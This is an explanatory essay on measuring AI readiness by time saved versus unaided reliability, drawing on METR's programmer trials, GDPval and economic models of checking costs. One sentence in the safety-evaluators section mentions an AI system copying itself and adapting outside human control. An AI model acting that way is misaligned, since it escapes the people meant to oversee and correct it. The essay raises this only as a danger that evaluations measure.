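# Time saved and unaided reliability as measures of AI readiness

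## Two questions about whether an AI system is ready for work

One way to judge whether an AI system is ready for some kind of work is to measure how much faster a person finishes the work with the system's help. Another is to measure how often the system completes all of the work alone, to an acceptable standard. People use both measures in arguments about jobs, software budgets and AI safety, sometimes interchangeably, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

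Suppose a programmer has to repair a fault in an online shop's billing code and write tests for the repair, a job that needs two hours of work. In one case, the programmer works with an AI assistant. They direct the work throughout, asking for code, reading the result, discarding some of it, correcting the rest and asking again. The repair takes an hour. In the other case, the programmer writes a paragraph describing the fault, gives it to an AI agent and turns to something else. The agent later returns a finished repair, which may be right or wrong.

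Both arrangements could use the same AI model. A programmer using the assistant loses a few minutes to a bad suggestion. If the agent makes a bad repair, the job is not done, and somebody still has to discover that.

### The terms

Time saved, or speedup, is the fall in the human time a task takes when the person may use AI. In the example one hour out of two disappears, which is a saving of 50%, or a ratio of 2. The two notations drift apart at the high end: a saving of 75% is a ratio of 4, and 90% is a ratio of 10. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define the change in time as

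S = (average completion time with AI allowed ÷ average completion time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice as long. The sign can go either way. What counts is the person's time and not the time on the clock. If an agent runs for three hours overnight, and the programmer spends twenty minutes briefing it and checking a good result, the saving on the two-hour job is an hour and forty minutes.

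"Two hours" here is a human completion time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do the task without AI. Researchers measure a task's length this way, though the AI may need only a few minutes. The time also depends on who does the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pays skilled contractors to attempt its test tasks without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might be much quicker. METR uses these times to estimate each agent's time horizon, the human completion time at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

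An agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. For the billing fault, it would open files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, without anyone typing in between. Programmers call the software that supplies the tools and runs the loop a scaffold or harness. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that tool permissions, the choice of tests and the rules for retrying can all change success and cost. A success rate therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold. Using an agent doesn't determine who is in charge of the work. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with an agent that can search and edit files and run commands, yet each programmer remained responsible for the job from start to finish.

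The unaided success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes acceptably from start to finish with no human intervention. End-to-end reliability is broader and covers how dependably the agent completes whole tasks unaided, including on repeated attempts and under small changes of conditions. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts at ten jobs, but one always completes the same eight while the other might fail any of the ten. A manager could safely give the first agent its eight jobs and leave the other two to a person, but could not divide the work this way with the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this objection to average success rates in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency (whether the same task gets the same result twice), robustness (whether the agent still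 works when an instruction is reworded or a tool fails), predictability (whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). The severity of failures is hard to judge from a success rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and some are catastrophic. It also recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as its final answer, because reliability depends on how the agent acts throughout.

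Delegation means handing an AI a whole task and stepping in only at the end, or not at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. It also lists features of a task that affect how much care the handover needs, including how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. For example, an agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that sends it.

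Oversight is the human work of watching, checking, correcting and stopping AI systems. Having a person in the process does not guarantee oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the person may get too little information, get it after the damage is done, or lack the power to stop the agent.

### Trials and benchmarks

The natural way to measure time saved is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly decide which people or tasks get AI and compare the results. If programmers chose for themselves, the comparison could mislead, because they might use AI on the easy jobs, or the keenest users might already be the fastest programmers. Becker and colleagues asked programmers to list real jobs from their own projects, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each job. The programmers made the list first because people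 with AI may write longer code or split one job into three, which would raise a count of lines or finished jobs without any more work getting done.

Researchers usually measure unaided success with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an agent works on each task alone, a program scores the result, and the researchers convert the score into a pass or a fail. Skilled professionals also attempt the tasks, but only so that the researchers know how long each one takes a person.

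Much of the literature on trials uses the word "uplift" for what they measure, but its meaning varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several usages. In a paper from the think tank RAND, the term means any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for studies of how much AI could help bad actors do harm. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

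Researchers can apply both instruments to the same kind of work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for computational reproducibility, which means rerunning a published paper's code and getting the same results. They tested agents alone on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks, and ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced papers with or without an agent. They did both because a benchmark can serve as a proxy for automation and still be a poor guide to how useful an agent is to a person working with it.

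### What each measure holds fixed

In a time-saving trial, the programmer keeps working until the repair is good enough, however little the AI contributed. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, a reviewer on the project usually had to be satisfied too. The result therefore stays roughly constant while the hours vary. In an autonomy test, no one helps the agent once it has its instructions, so the result varies.

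The same AI mistake therefore affects the two measures differently. Suppose the AI repairs the billing fault but forgets the tests. In the trial, the programmer notices and writes the tests, which adds fifteen minutes to the time recorded. In the benchmark, the attempt fails and scores the same as gibberish. The trial gives partial credit for the repair without anyone having to design a scoring rule for it.

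Trials also count checking time, the human time needed to find out whether an AI's output is acceptable, while benchmarks leave it out. In a trial, the measured time includes the programmer's reading and testing. A benchmark comes with a marking program, so finding out whether the agent succeeded takes no human time, but few jobs at work come with such a program. However, if a faulty repair gets past both programmer and reviewer, a trial counts the job as done.

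In practice, neither measure fully holds constant what it is meant to. In an update on a later round of its programmer trial, METR (2026) listed several problems. Some programmers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. Some were less likely to finish a job when they had been randomly assigned to do it without AI. Others ran an agent in the background while they worked on something unrelated, and then found it hard to say how long the job had taken. Autonomy tests also include hidden human work, because someone has already written clear instructions and a clear criterion of success, and writing these is often a large part of a real job.

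Much actual use falls between the two designs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks whether agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them and, separately, whether a person had to intervene. A task completed correctly after three interventions is a success for the researcher, but it doesn't count towards the unaided success rate. The company's phrase "automated research intern" likewise means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

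### How the two come apart

A tool can save a great deal of time even if it almost never finishes a job alone. Suppose an AI working alone attempts twenty billing repairs. It gets one right, and the other nineteen are nearly right but make one wrong assumption about how the shop rounds its taxes. Its unaided success rate is 5%. A programmer who knows the shop's rules spots the assumption in minutes, and the two-hour job takes half an hour. In *New Paper*, an essay on their reliability research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe this as a "discount", because tools that assist a person don't need to be as reliable when someone reviews the output.

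Conversely, an agent may return a correct repair nine times in ten and still save little time, because the programmer does not know which repairs are correct. If customers' money depends on the code, the programmer has to read every repair carefully, and understanding the agent's code can take most of the time that writing it would have taken. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes scientists in this position, who do nearly as much thinking as before but now devote it to checking. The expected time for a job therefore depends on how long checking takes as well as on the success rate.

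How much this matters depends on the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how much fresh human judgement they need and how far a machine can check the result. An agent can handle a routine bug fix that has good automatic tests, and the human effort stays about the same however large the fix is. A standard business report needs no more fresh judgement, but automatic tests can't check it, so a person has to review it and the human effort grows with the size of the task.

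The time saved by an AI system can look excellent when nobody checks its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the output, and argues that when automation gets cheaper faster than verification does, firms come under pressure to deploy unverified work. Measurements of time saved do not count the errors that people accept as good work and discover later or never.

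### Who asks, and why

Economists have mostly asked about time. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues call a task "exposed" if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could cut the time it takes by at least half at equivalent quality. A two-hour job, for example, would have to take one hour or less. Equivalent quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) still applies this test to tasks from job postings. The test does not require that the AI could do the task alone. Eloundou and colleagues found that their label corresponded closely to whether the AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, but an AI that can do only the core of a billing repair would still need someone to finish it.

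Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Exposure Scores* that governments are relying on scores built for a much narrower question to learn which workers need protection. Some newer work separates time saved from unaided reliability. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) includes a grading scheme with a separate tier for full automation, and a simulation that breaks a task into steps and aggregates the time AI would save on each.

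Which measure matters to an employer depends on what it is buying. Time saved matters most to a firm buying assistants for its programmers, while reliability matters most to one whose bot answers customers with no employee checking the replies. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the second kind of firm set a minimum reliability before release, much as aviation requires certification. A firm that only wants to save time can still budget badly. According to *Beyond Code Generation*, companies often pay for AI licences before they pay for the capacity to verify the output, so the bottleneck moves from writing to review. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the old management question of span of control, which here means how many agents one expert can oversee before tiredness lets too many errors through.

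Forecasters want a measure they can track over many years, and success on tasks of known human length gives them one. Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon partly because ordinary benchmarks offer no good way to compare very weak models with very strong ones. It is hard to decide which success rate to require. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that real tasks often call for 95% or more, but concedes that the right figure is generally unclear. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measure, warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated. It adds that nobody can convert a horizon into a speedup without knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand.

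Safety evaluators need both measures because they worry about different dangers. A person might manage something harmful with an AI's help that they could not manage without it. To find out, evaluators have to run a trial comparing people with and without AI. An AI system might also do harm with no person involved, for instance by copying itself and adapting outside human control, as Kwa and colleagues mention. Assessing that danger requires measuring unaided success rather than time saved. Many AI developers have committed to safeguards that apply when their models reach certain capability thresholds, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds the wording of many of these thresholds ambiguous. They refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI.

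METR is also interested in programmers' productivity because it affects the speed of AI research. If AI tools speed up the people who build AI, progress can accelerate well before any agent can do their jobs alone.

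## How the success rate, the cost of checking and time saved are related

A short formula connects the two measures. Suppose the shop's billing code has another, smaller fault, which the programmer could repair in an hour without AI. Call this human completion time h. Writing instructions for an agent takes s minutes of the programmer's time, checking the agent's repair takes v minutes, and the agent's unaided success rate on such repairs is p. Assume that the check catches every bad repair, and that the programmer then throws the bad repair away and does the job by hand. The programmer's expected time is

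s + v + (1 − p)h

The programmer spends s and v on every repair, but h only when the agent has failed. The agent's running time doesn't count.

### Checking every result

If h is 60 minutes, s is 5 minutes, v is 10 minutes and p is 0.7, the expected time is 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes. The programmer saves 45% of the hour even though the agent fails three times in ten. If the code is so tangled that a proper check takes 40 minutes, the expected time rises to 63 minutes, slightly longer than the task takes without the agent, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases.

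Using the agent saves time whenever p is greater than (s + v)/h. The break-even success rate is 25% with the ten-minute check and 75% with the forty-minute check. Even if the agent never failed, a programmer who kept checking its work would still spend s + v minutes on each task, so the speedup could not exceed 4 with the ten-minute check or 1.33 with the forty-minute check.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, applies nearly the same formula to 220 tasks, but with the model's running time in place of s. The tasks took 404 minutes on average by the experts' own estimates, and reviewing a model's work took 109. GPT-5's running time was about 4.5 minutes. Graders preferred its work to a human expert's 39% of the time, and the formula treats every other case as a failure that the expert redoes in full. The average total is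 therefore 360 minutes per task, a speedup of 1.12. Dividing 404 minutes by the model's running time alone gives a speedup of 90.

The break-even success rate in this setting is about 28%, and older models fall on either side of it. GPT-4o, with a 12.5% win rate, made the work slower (a speedup of 0.87), while o4-mini, at 29.1%, roughly broke even (1.02). Current models are much stronger, but a better model does not by itself shorten the 109 minutes an expert spends reviewing each output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if experts keep reviewing every output at that pace, the speedup can't exceed about 3.7, however good or fast the model becomes.

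### Leaving out the check

The programmer could also accept the agent's repairs unread. Let L be the total cost of an undetected error, in minutes of human time, including finding the fault later, repairing it and refunding customers. The expected cost is then s + (1 − p)L. This is lower than the expected cost with checking when

L < h + v/(1 − p)

At p = 0.7 with the ten-minute check, skipping the check is better only if an undetected error wastes less than about 93 minutes. At p = 0.99 the limit is 1,060 minutes, or nearly 18 hours. The limit rises because checks find fewer faults as the agent improves. For each bad repair found, the programmer spends about 33 minutes on checks at p = 0.7 and 1,000 minutes at p = 0.99.

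Solving for p gives the success rate at which the programmer can reasonably stop checking.

| Cost of an undetected error | Success rate above which a ten-minute check no longer pays |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 83.3% |
| 10 hours | 98.1% |
| 100 hours | 99.8% |

The same agent could be ready to work unchecked on an internal report and nowhere near ready to work unchecked on customers' bills.

The programmer also needs evidence that the agent is this reliable. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some threshold, someone has to check a number of outputs equal to about 3 divided by the threshold and find no errors. For the ten-hour error in the table, that means about 160 good repairs in a row, all on the same kind of work.

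Whether to check also depends on who loses time when there is a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time. If an undetected error loses the programmer 100 minutes, even a diligent, well-informed programmer would skip the ten-minute check, because the expected loss is 15 minutes without it and 21 with it. But if the same error loses the shop 600 minutes, the shop's expected loss without the check is 65 minutes. Huang and colleagues also show that the best choice tends to switch abruptly as skill at spotting errors changes, so two employees with almost equal skill may work in completely different ways.

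*Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) measures how adding an AI reviewer affects the time taken by a process that already runs automatic tests on rewritten code. The reviewer added 5.6 seconds for each good change and saved 8.8 seconds for each faulty one by stopping it before the tests ran. It therefore saves time overall only if more than about 39% of incoming changes are faulty. The faults were planted and the figure is specific to that workload, but the calculation has the same form as the programmer's.

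### Amdahl's law

The formula treats the repair as a single block that the agent either finishes or doesn't. AI often speeds up only part of a job, and then the rest of the job limits the gain. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If a share f of the time goes on work that becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

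Suppose a programmer spends 30% of an eight-hour day writing code, and AI halves that time. The day's work now takes 6 hours 48 minutes, a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18. Even if the AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, the speedup would be only 1.43, because meetings, design and reviews would take as long as before. If halving the coding time adds half an hour of checking the AI's code, the speedup falls from 1.18 to about 1.10.

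A report that AI "doubles speed" means little without the share of working time it applies to. The share of activities can be misleading, because AI might help with eight of a job's ten activities but not with the two that take up most of the week.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988 John Gustafson proposed an alternative for cases where the problem grows with the available computing power. A programmer who still spends 30% of the day on code, but now writes it twice as fast, does 1.3 times as much work by this measure. That is a real gain only if somebody wants the extra code and it doesn't need extra meetings, design or review.

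### The O-ring model

Amdahl's law covers only the time a job takes, but an agent could save hours on one step and ruin the result. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives the standard economic model of work that one bad step can ruin. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

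In Kremer's model, each task has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that is expected to survive the worker's performance of that task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or a flaw that always takes 5% off its value. The product's expected value is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Because the qualities multiply, good work on one task is worth more when the other tasks also go well. Quantity can't make up for quality either, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

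Kremer also considers work done in stages, where workers can spot a mistake before anyone builds on it. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. A mistake late in the process destroys more work, so the most reliable workers belong at the end. This is an argument for firms to give AI agents the early steps, provided someone checks the result before the expensive steps begin.

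Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use the model to ask what happens when a machine takes over some steps and a person keeps the others. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay from Alex Imas's newsletter, explains the mechanism. The person has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each step is proportional to the time spent on it. When a machine takes one step, the person has more time for the rest and does them better, which the essay calls the focus effect.

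For example, suppose a job has four equal steps, a person does each step at a quality of 1, and AI can do any step at a quality of 0.7. If AI does two of the steps, the person can spend twice as long on each of the other two, so the output is 0.7 × 0.7 × 2 × 2 = 1.96.

| Steps done by AI | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.24 |

In this example, the AI is worse than the person at every step. Output nearly doubles when the AI does half the job, but falls by three quarters when it does the whole job. A trial of the AI as an assistant and a test of the AI alone would therefore give opposite but correct impressions.

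The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that doubling the time doubles the quality, which is often false. A programmer who already gets each step right 98% of the time can gain almost nothing from more time. If AI with a 70% success rate does one of those steps and nobody checks it, the chance that the whole job is right falls by more than a quarter. The focus effect matters most where people are short of time and extra care would improve the remaining steps.

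Gans and Goldfarb conclude that people can't decide which steps to automate one at a time, because automating one step changes the value of automating the others. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the time spent checking. In their model, AI can do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last. Suppose a data scientist could fetch some data by hand in 10 minutes. With AI, each attempt would take 10 minutes to instruct and check and would succeed 80% of the time, for an average of 12.5 minutes, so fetching by hand is faster. But suppose AI already does the next step, the analysis, at 10 minutes per attempt with a 90% success rate. Fetching by hand and then using AI for the analysis takes 21 minutes on average. Giving AI both steps, with a single check at the end, takes about 14.

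Longer chains fail more often, so lengthening a chain eventually stops being worthwhile. The benefit also depends on the final check catching earlier mistakes without extra effort, which is doubtful because wrong data can be easy to miss in a polished report. Demirer and colleagues find some support for the model in data on American occupations. The steps that people give to AI tend to be next to one another, and people use AI for fewer of the suitable steps in jobs where those steps are scattered. However, the researchers had a GPT model order each occupation's steps, and the patterns don't prove that less checking is the cause.

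### Relaxing the assumptions

A programmer rarely throws away a whole repair because one line is wrong. If fixing a bad repair takes 15 minutes instead of 60, the expected time in the first example drops from 33 minutes to 19.5. Even with an agent that succeeded only one time in twenty, the job would take about 29 minutes instead of an hour. The unaided success rate matters much less when failures are easy to fix.

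The same assumption accounts for most of the uncertainty in the *GDPval* estimate. Lijo varies the time needed to fix a failed output from nothing to a full redo, and finds a speedup for GPT-5 of between 1.12 and 3.56. The lower end is probably too pessimistic. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the outputs that had lost to a human's, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the failures had to be redone, the formula would give a speedup of about 2.2. But about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that their formula leaves out the consequences of such mistakes.

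Another option after a failure is to run the agent again. Each further attempt takes s + v minutes and has a chance p of saving h, so retrying saves time on average if the success rate is above the same break-even rate as for the first attempt. With the ten-minute check, retrying until the agent succeeds takes about 21 minutes on average (15 ÷ 0.7). In *GDPval*, repeated attempts raise the speedup from 1.12 to 1.39 for GPT-5 but lower it from 0.87 to 0.46 for GPT-4o, whose success rate was already below break-even.

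This calculation treats attempts as independent. If the agent always repairs the same 70% of faults and never the other 30%, a second attempt after a failure never succeeds, and making one raises the average time from 33 minutes to 37.5. But a person who has seen the first failure can write better instructions and check the next attempt faster. Patwardhan and colleagues say that ignoring this biases their estimate against the models.

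Running several agents at once doesn't change the human time per repair. At 33 minutes per repair, a programmer can complete fewer than two an hour however many agents are running, and checking soon takes up the whole working day. Several agents can also attempt the same repair. With three independent attempts at p = 0.7, there is a 97% chance that at least one is good. If automatic tests can pick out a good one, the programmer checks only that one, and the expected time falls to about 17 minutes. Without such tests, the programmer has to read the attempts in turn until one passes, and the expected time is about 20 minutes.

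The most dangerous assumption is that checks catch every bad repair. Suppose the ten-minute check catches 80% of them and each one it misses takes up ten hours later. The expected time is 5 + 10 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600), or about 65 minutes, so the agent now takes more time than it saves. Timing the programmer with a stopwatch would still show a saving of more than half, because the programmer stops work after 29 minutes on average and the rest of the time is lost later.

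People also make mistakes without AI, so a fair comparison counts only the additional errors. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the additional errors per task to find how long an error can take to fix before the AI is no longer worth using. One of his examples is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without GPT-4, but their rate of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, which seems unlikely for advice that a client has acted on.

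A more reliable agent doesn't necessarily leave fewer undetected errors. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds less than the one before. Someone who knows the agent's error rate will check less as the agent improves, and in the model the reduced checking exactly offsets the improvement. The work gets faster, but the share of finished outputs with an undetected error stays the same until the agent is so reliable that checking stops. The exact offset depends on how Lijo assumes the yield of each extra minute declines. Under a wider range of assumptions, people who overestimate an agent's reliability finish sooner and miss more errors.

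Lijo tested this second result on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. Wrong figures appeared in 30% of the briefs. When told this rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it left 29 of 40 briefs entirely unchecked, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the reviewer's instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused a later loss of 135 minutes per brief. The experiment was small and used only one model as the reviewer, so it is weak evidence about people.

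## Randomised trials of time saved

An employer rarely knows in advance how often an agent will succeed or how long its work will take to check, so a formula for expected time gives only a rough estimate. A randomised trial avoids this problem by timing whole jobs, including prompting, checking and repair. In the best-known trial of this kind, AI made people slower. Becker and colleagues ran it at METR between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change.

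### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The developers knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years and contributed 1,500 changes on average. The projects were about ten years old, had more than a million lines of code each and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to work on real tasks from these projects, mainly bug reports and feature requests. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

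Before the simulated coin flip, each developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were then among the best available. The developers recorded their screens and reported the hours they spent, including time on changes that a reviewer asked for.

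Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the data are reasonably consistent with a slowdown anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate.

The raw averages differed by more, 34%. But the developers had forecast slightly longer times for the tasks that later fell into the AI group, which suggests that chance had put harder tasks there. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression of roughly this form:

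log(time) = a + b × (AI allowed) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

"AI allowed" is 1 if AI is allowed and 0 if it is not, and e^b − 1 is the percentage change in time. Taking logarithms amounts to assuming that AI changes the length of a task by a percentage rather than a fixed number of minutes. Other estimation methods gave similar estimates of the slowdown.

### Why the developers were slower

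Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which presumably led them to use it where it didn't help. They already knew the code, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the developers said AI performed worse in them. Making an acceptable change often required unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

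These explanations fit the formula for expected time. An expert who knows the code can do the job quickly by hand, so the AI can save fewer minutes, while writing the prompt and checking the output still take time. The break-even success rate is therefore high, and the AI's actual success rate was low.

The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for the AI, and some writing prompts, and they were idle somewhat more. One participant's project had test conventions that the agent kept ignoring, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. After the participant refined the prompt, the agent could write three or four good tests in a row, but it always went wrong eventually, and the participant had to start a new session.

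The evidence was unclear for nine other explanations of the slowdown. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they had AI, so they may have done more than the task required, but those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less. Some developers found working with AI less tiring, so they may have accepted a slower pace. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so inexperience may not explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, including cheating and the use of outdated models. They warn that each of these comparisons uses only a small part of an already small dataset.

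The result applies to developers who needed little help and were using early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues say it is consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that more reliable AI could speed up even these developers.

### The gap between belief and measurement

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, although METR had offered both groups money for accurate answers. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes with it, actually needed 71, and afterwards believed they had needed 48.

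Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so experience does little to correct a wrong belief about the difference.

Surveys of time saved are hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the questions were about the value of the work instead of its speed, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected a difference, because people with AI take on jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the dashboard doesn't matter much to the project.

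Even the lower figures may be inflated. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could view public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may also have overcorrected.

However, researchers cannot correct a survey answer simply by subtracting 40 percentage points. METR knows of only one study that has compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and outcome, its own trial of 16 developers using tools that are now well out of date.

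### The second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then many developers were using agents that worked more independently, such as Claude Code and Codex.

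With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, although the 18% estimate is a large change from the 19% slowdown.

METR doubts the figures, mainly because AI had become so popular that more developers refused to join an experiment that required them to do half of their tasks without it. Those who refused were probably the ones who benefited most from AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too.

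Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts three of them to half an hour but doesn't speed up the other seven. The true saving is 4.5 hours out of 20, or 22.5%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, then however carefully METR randomises the rest, the trial will find no saving.

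Recorded times were less reliable when developers ran agents in the background. Developers who counted all of an agent's running time would understate the time saved, and those who forgot the minutes they spent checking on it would overstate it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. It thinks developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

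A reanalysis of the published data found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. For the developer whom AI appeared to help most, it was 25%. If the trial is missing half of the relevant work, and that half resembles the upper end of what METR observed, the overall saving would be about 20%.

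The reanalysis is an illustration, not a correction. Its figures have no measure of uncertainty, and the choice of a one-hour cut-off made the difference between tasks look larger. The missing tasks may also be unlike any in the data. Going from 20 hours to two saves 90%, far outside the range the reanalysis considers.

METR has considered several new designs. It could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either always or never with AI. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part if they might have to give up AI altogether. METR could also give everyone the same task.

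In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, which removes one reason for refusing to take part. But it measures the progress from one model to another on a single task, so an employer can't use it to work out how much time AI saves compared with having none.

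### Other trials with programmers

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI saves time. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, with or without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, similar to what they might do at work, and let some of them use three of the company's AI features.

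| Trial | Work | AI tools | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small web server | GitHub Copilot | −56% (−21% to −89%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | One complex task at Google | Google's tools, summer 2024 | about −21% (wide interval) |
| Becker and colleagues | 246 tasks in familiar projects | Mainly Cursor, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| METR, returning developers | Tasks in their own projects | Chosen by developers, from August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
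| METR, new developers | Tasks in their own projects | Chosen by developers, from August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The saving was largest on the easiest and most self-contained task. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference between the results of the Copilot trial and METR's first trial to the complexity of the tasks. Becker and colleagues add that the web server task was unlike most programming work. Participants could see the automatic tests that their code had to pass, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. Checking code with automatic tests takes almost no time, and the task had no unwritten rules for the AI to miss.

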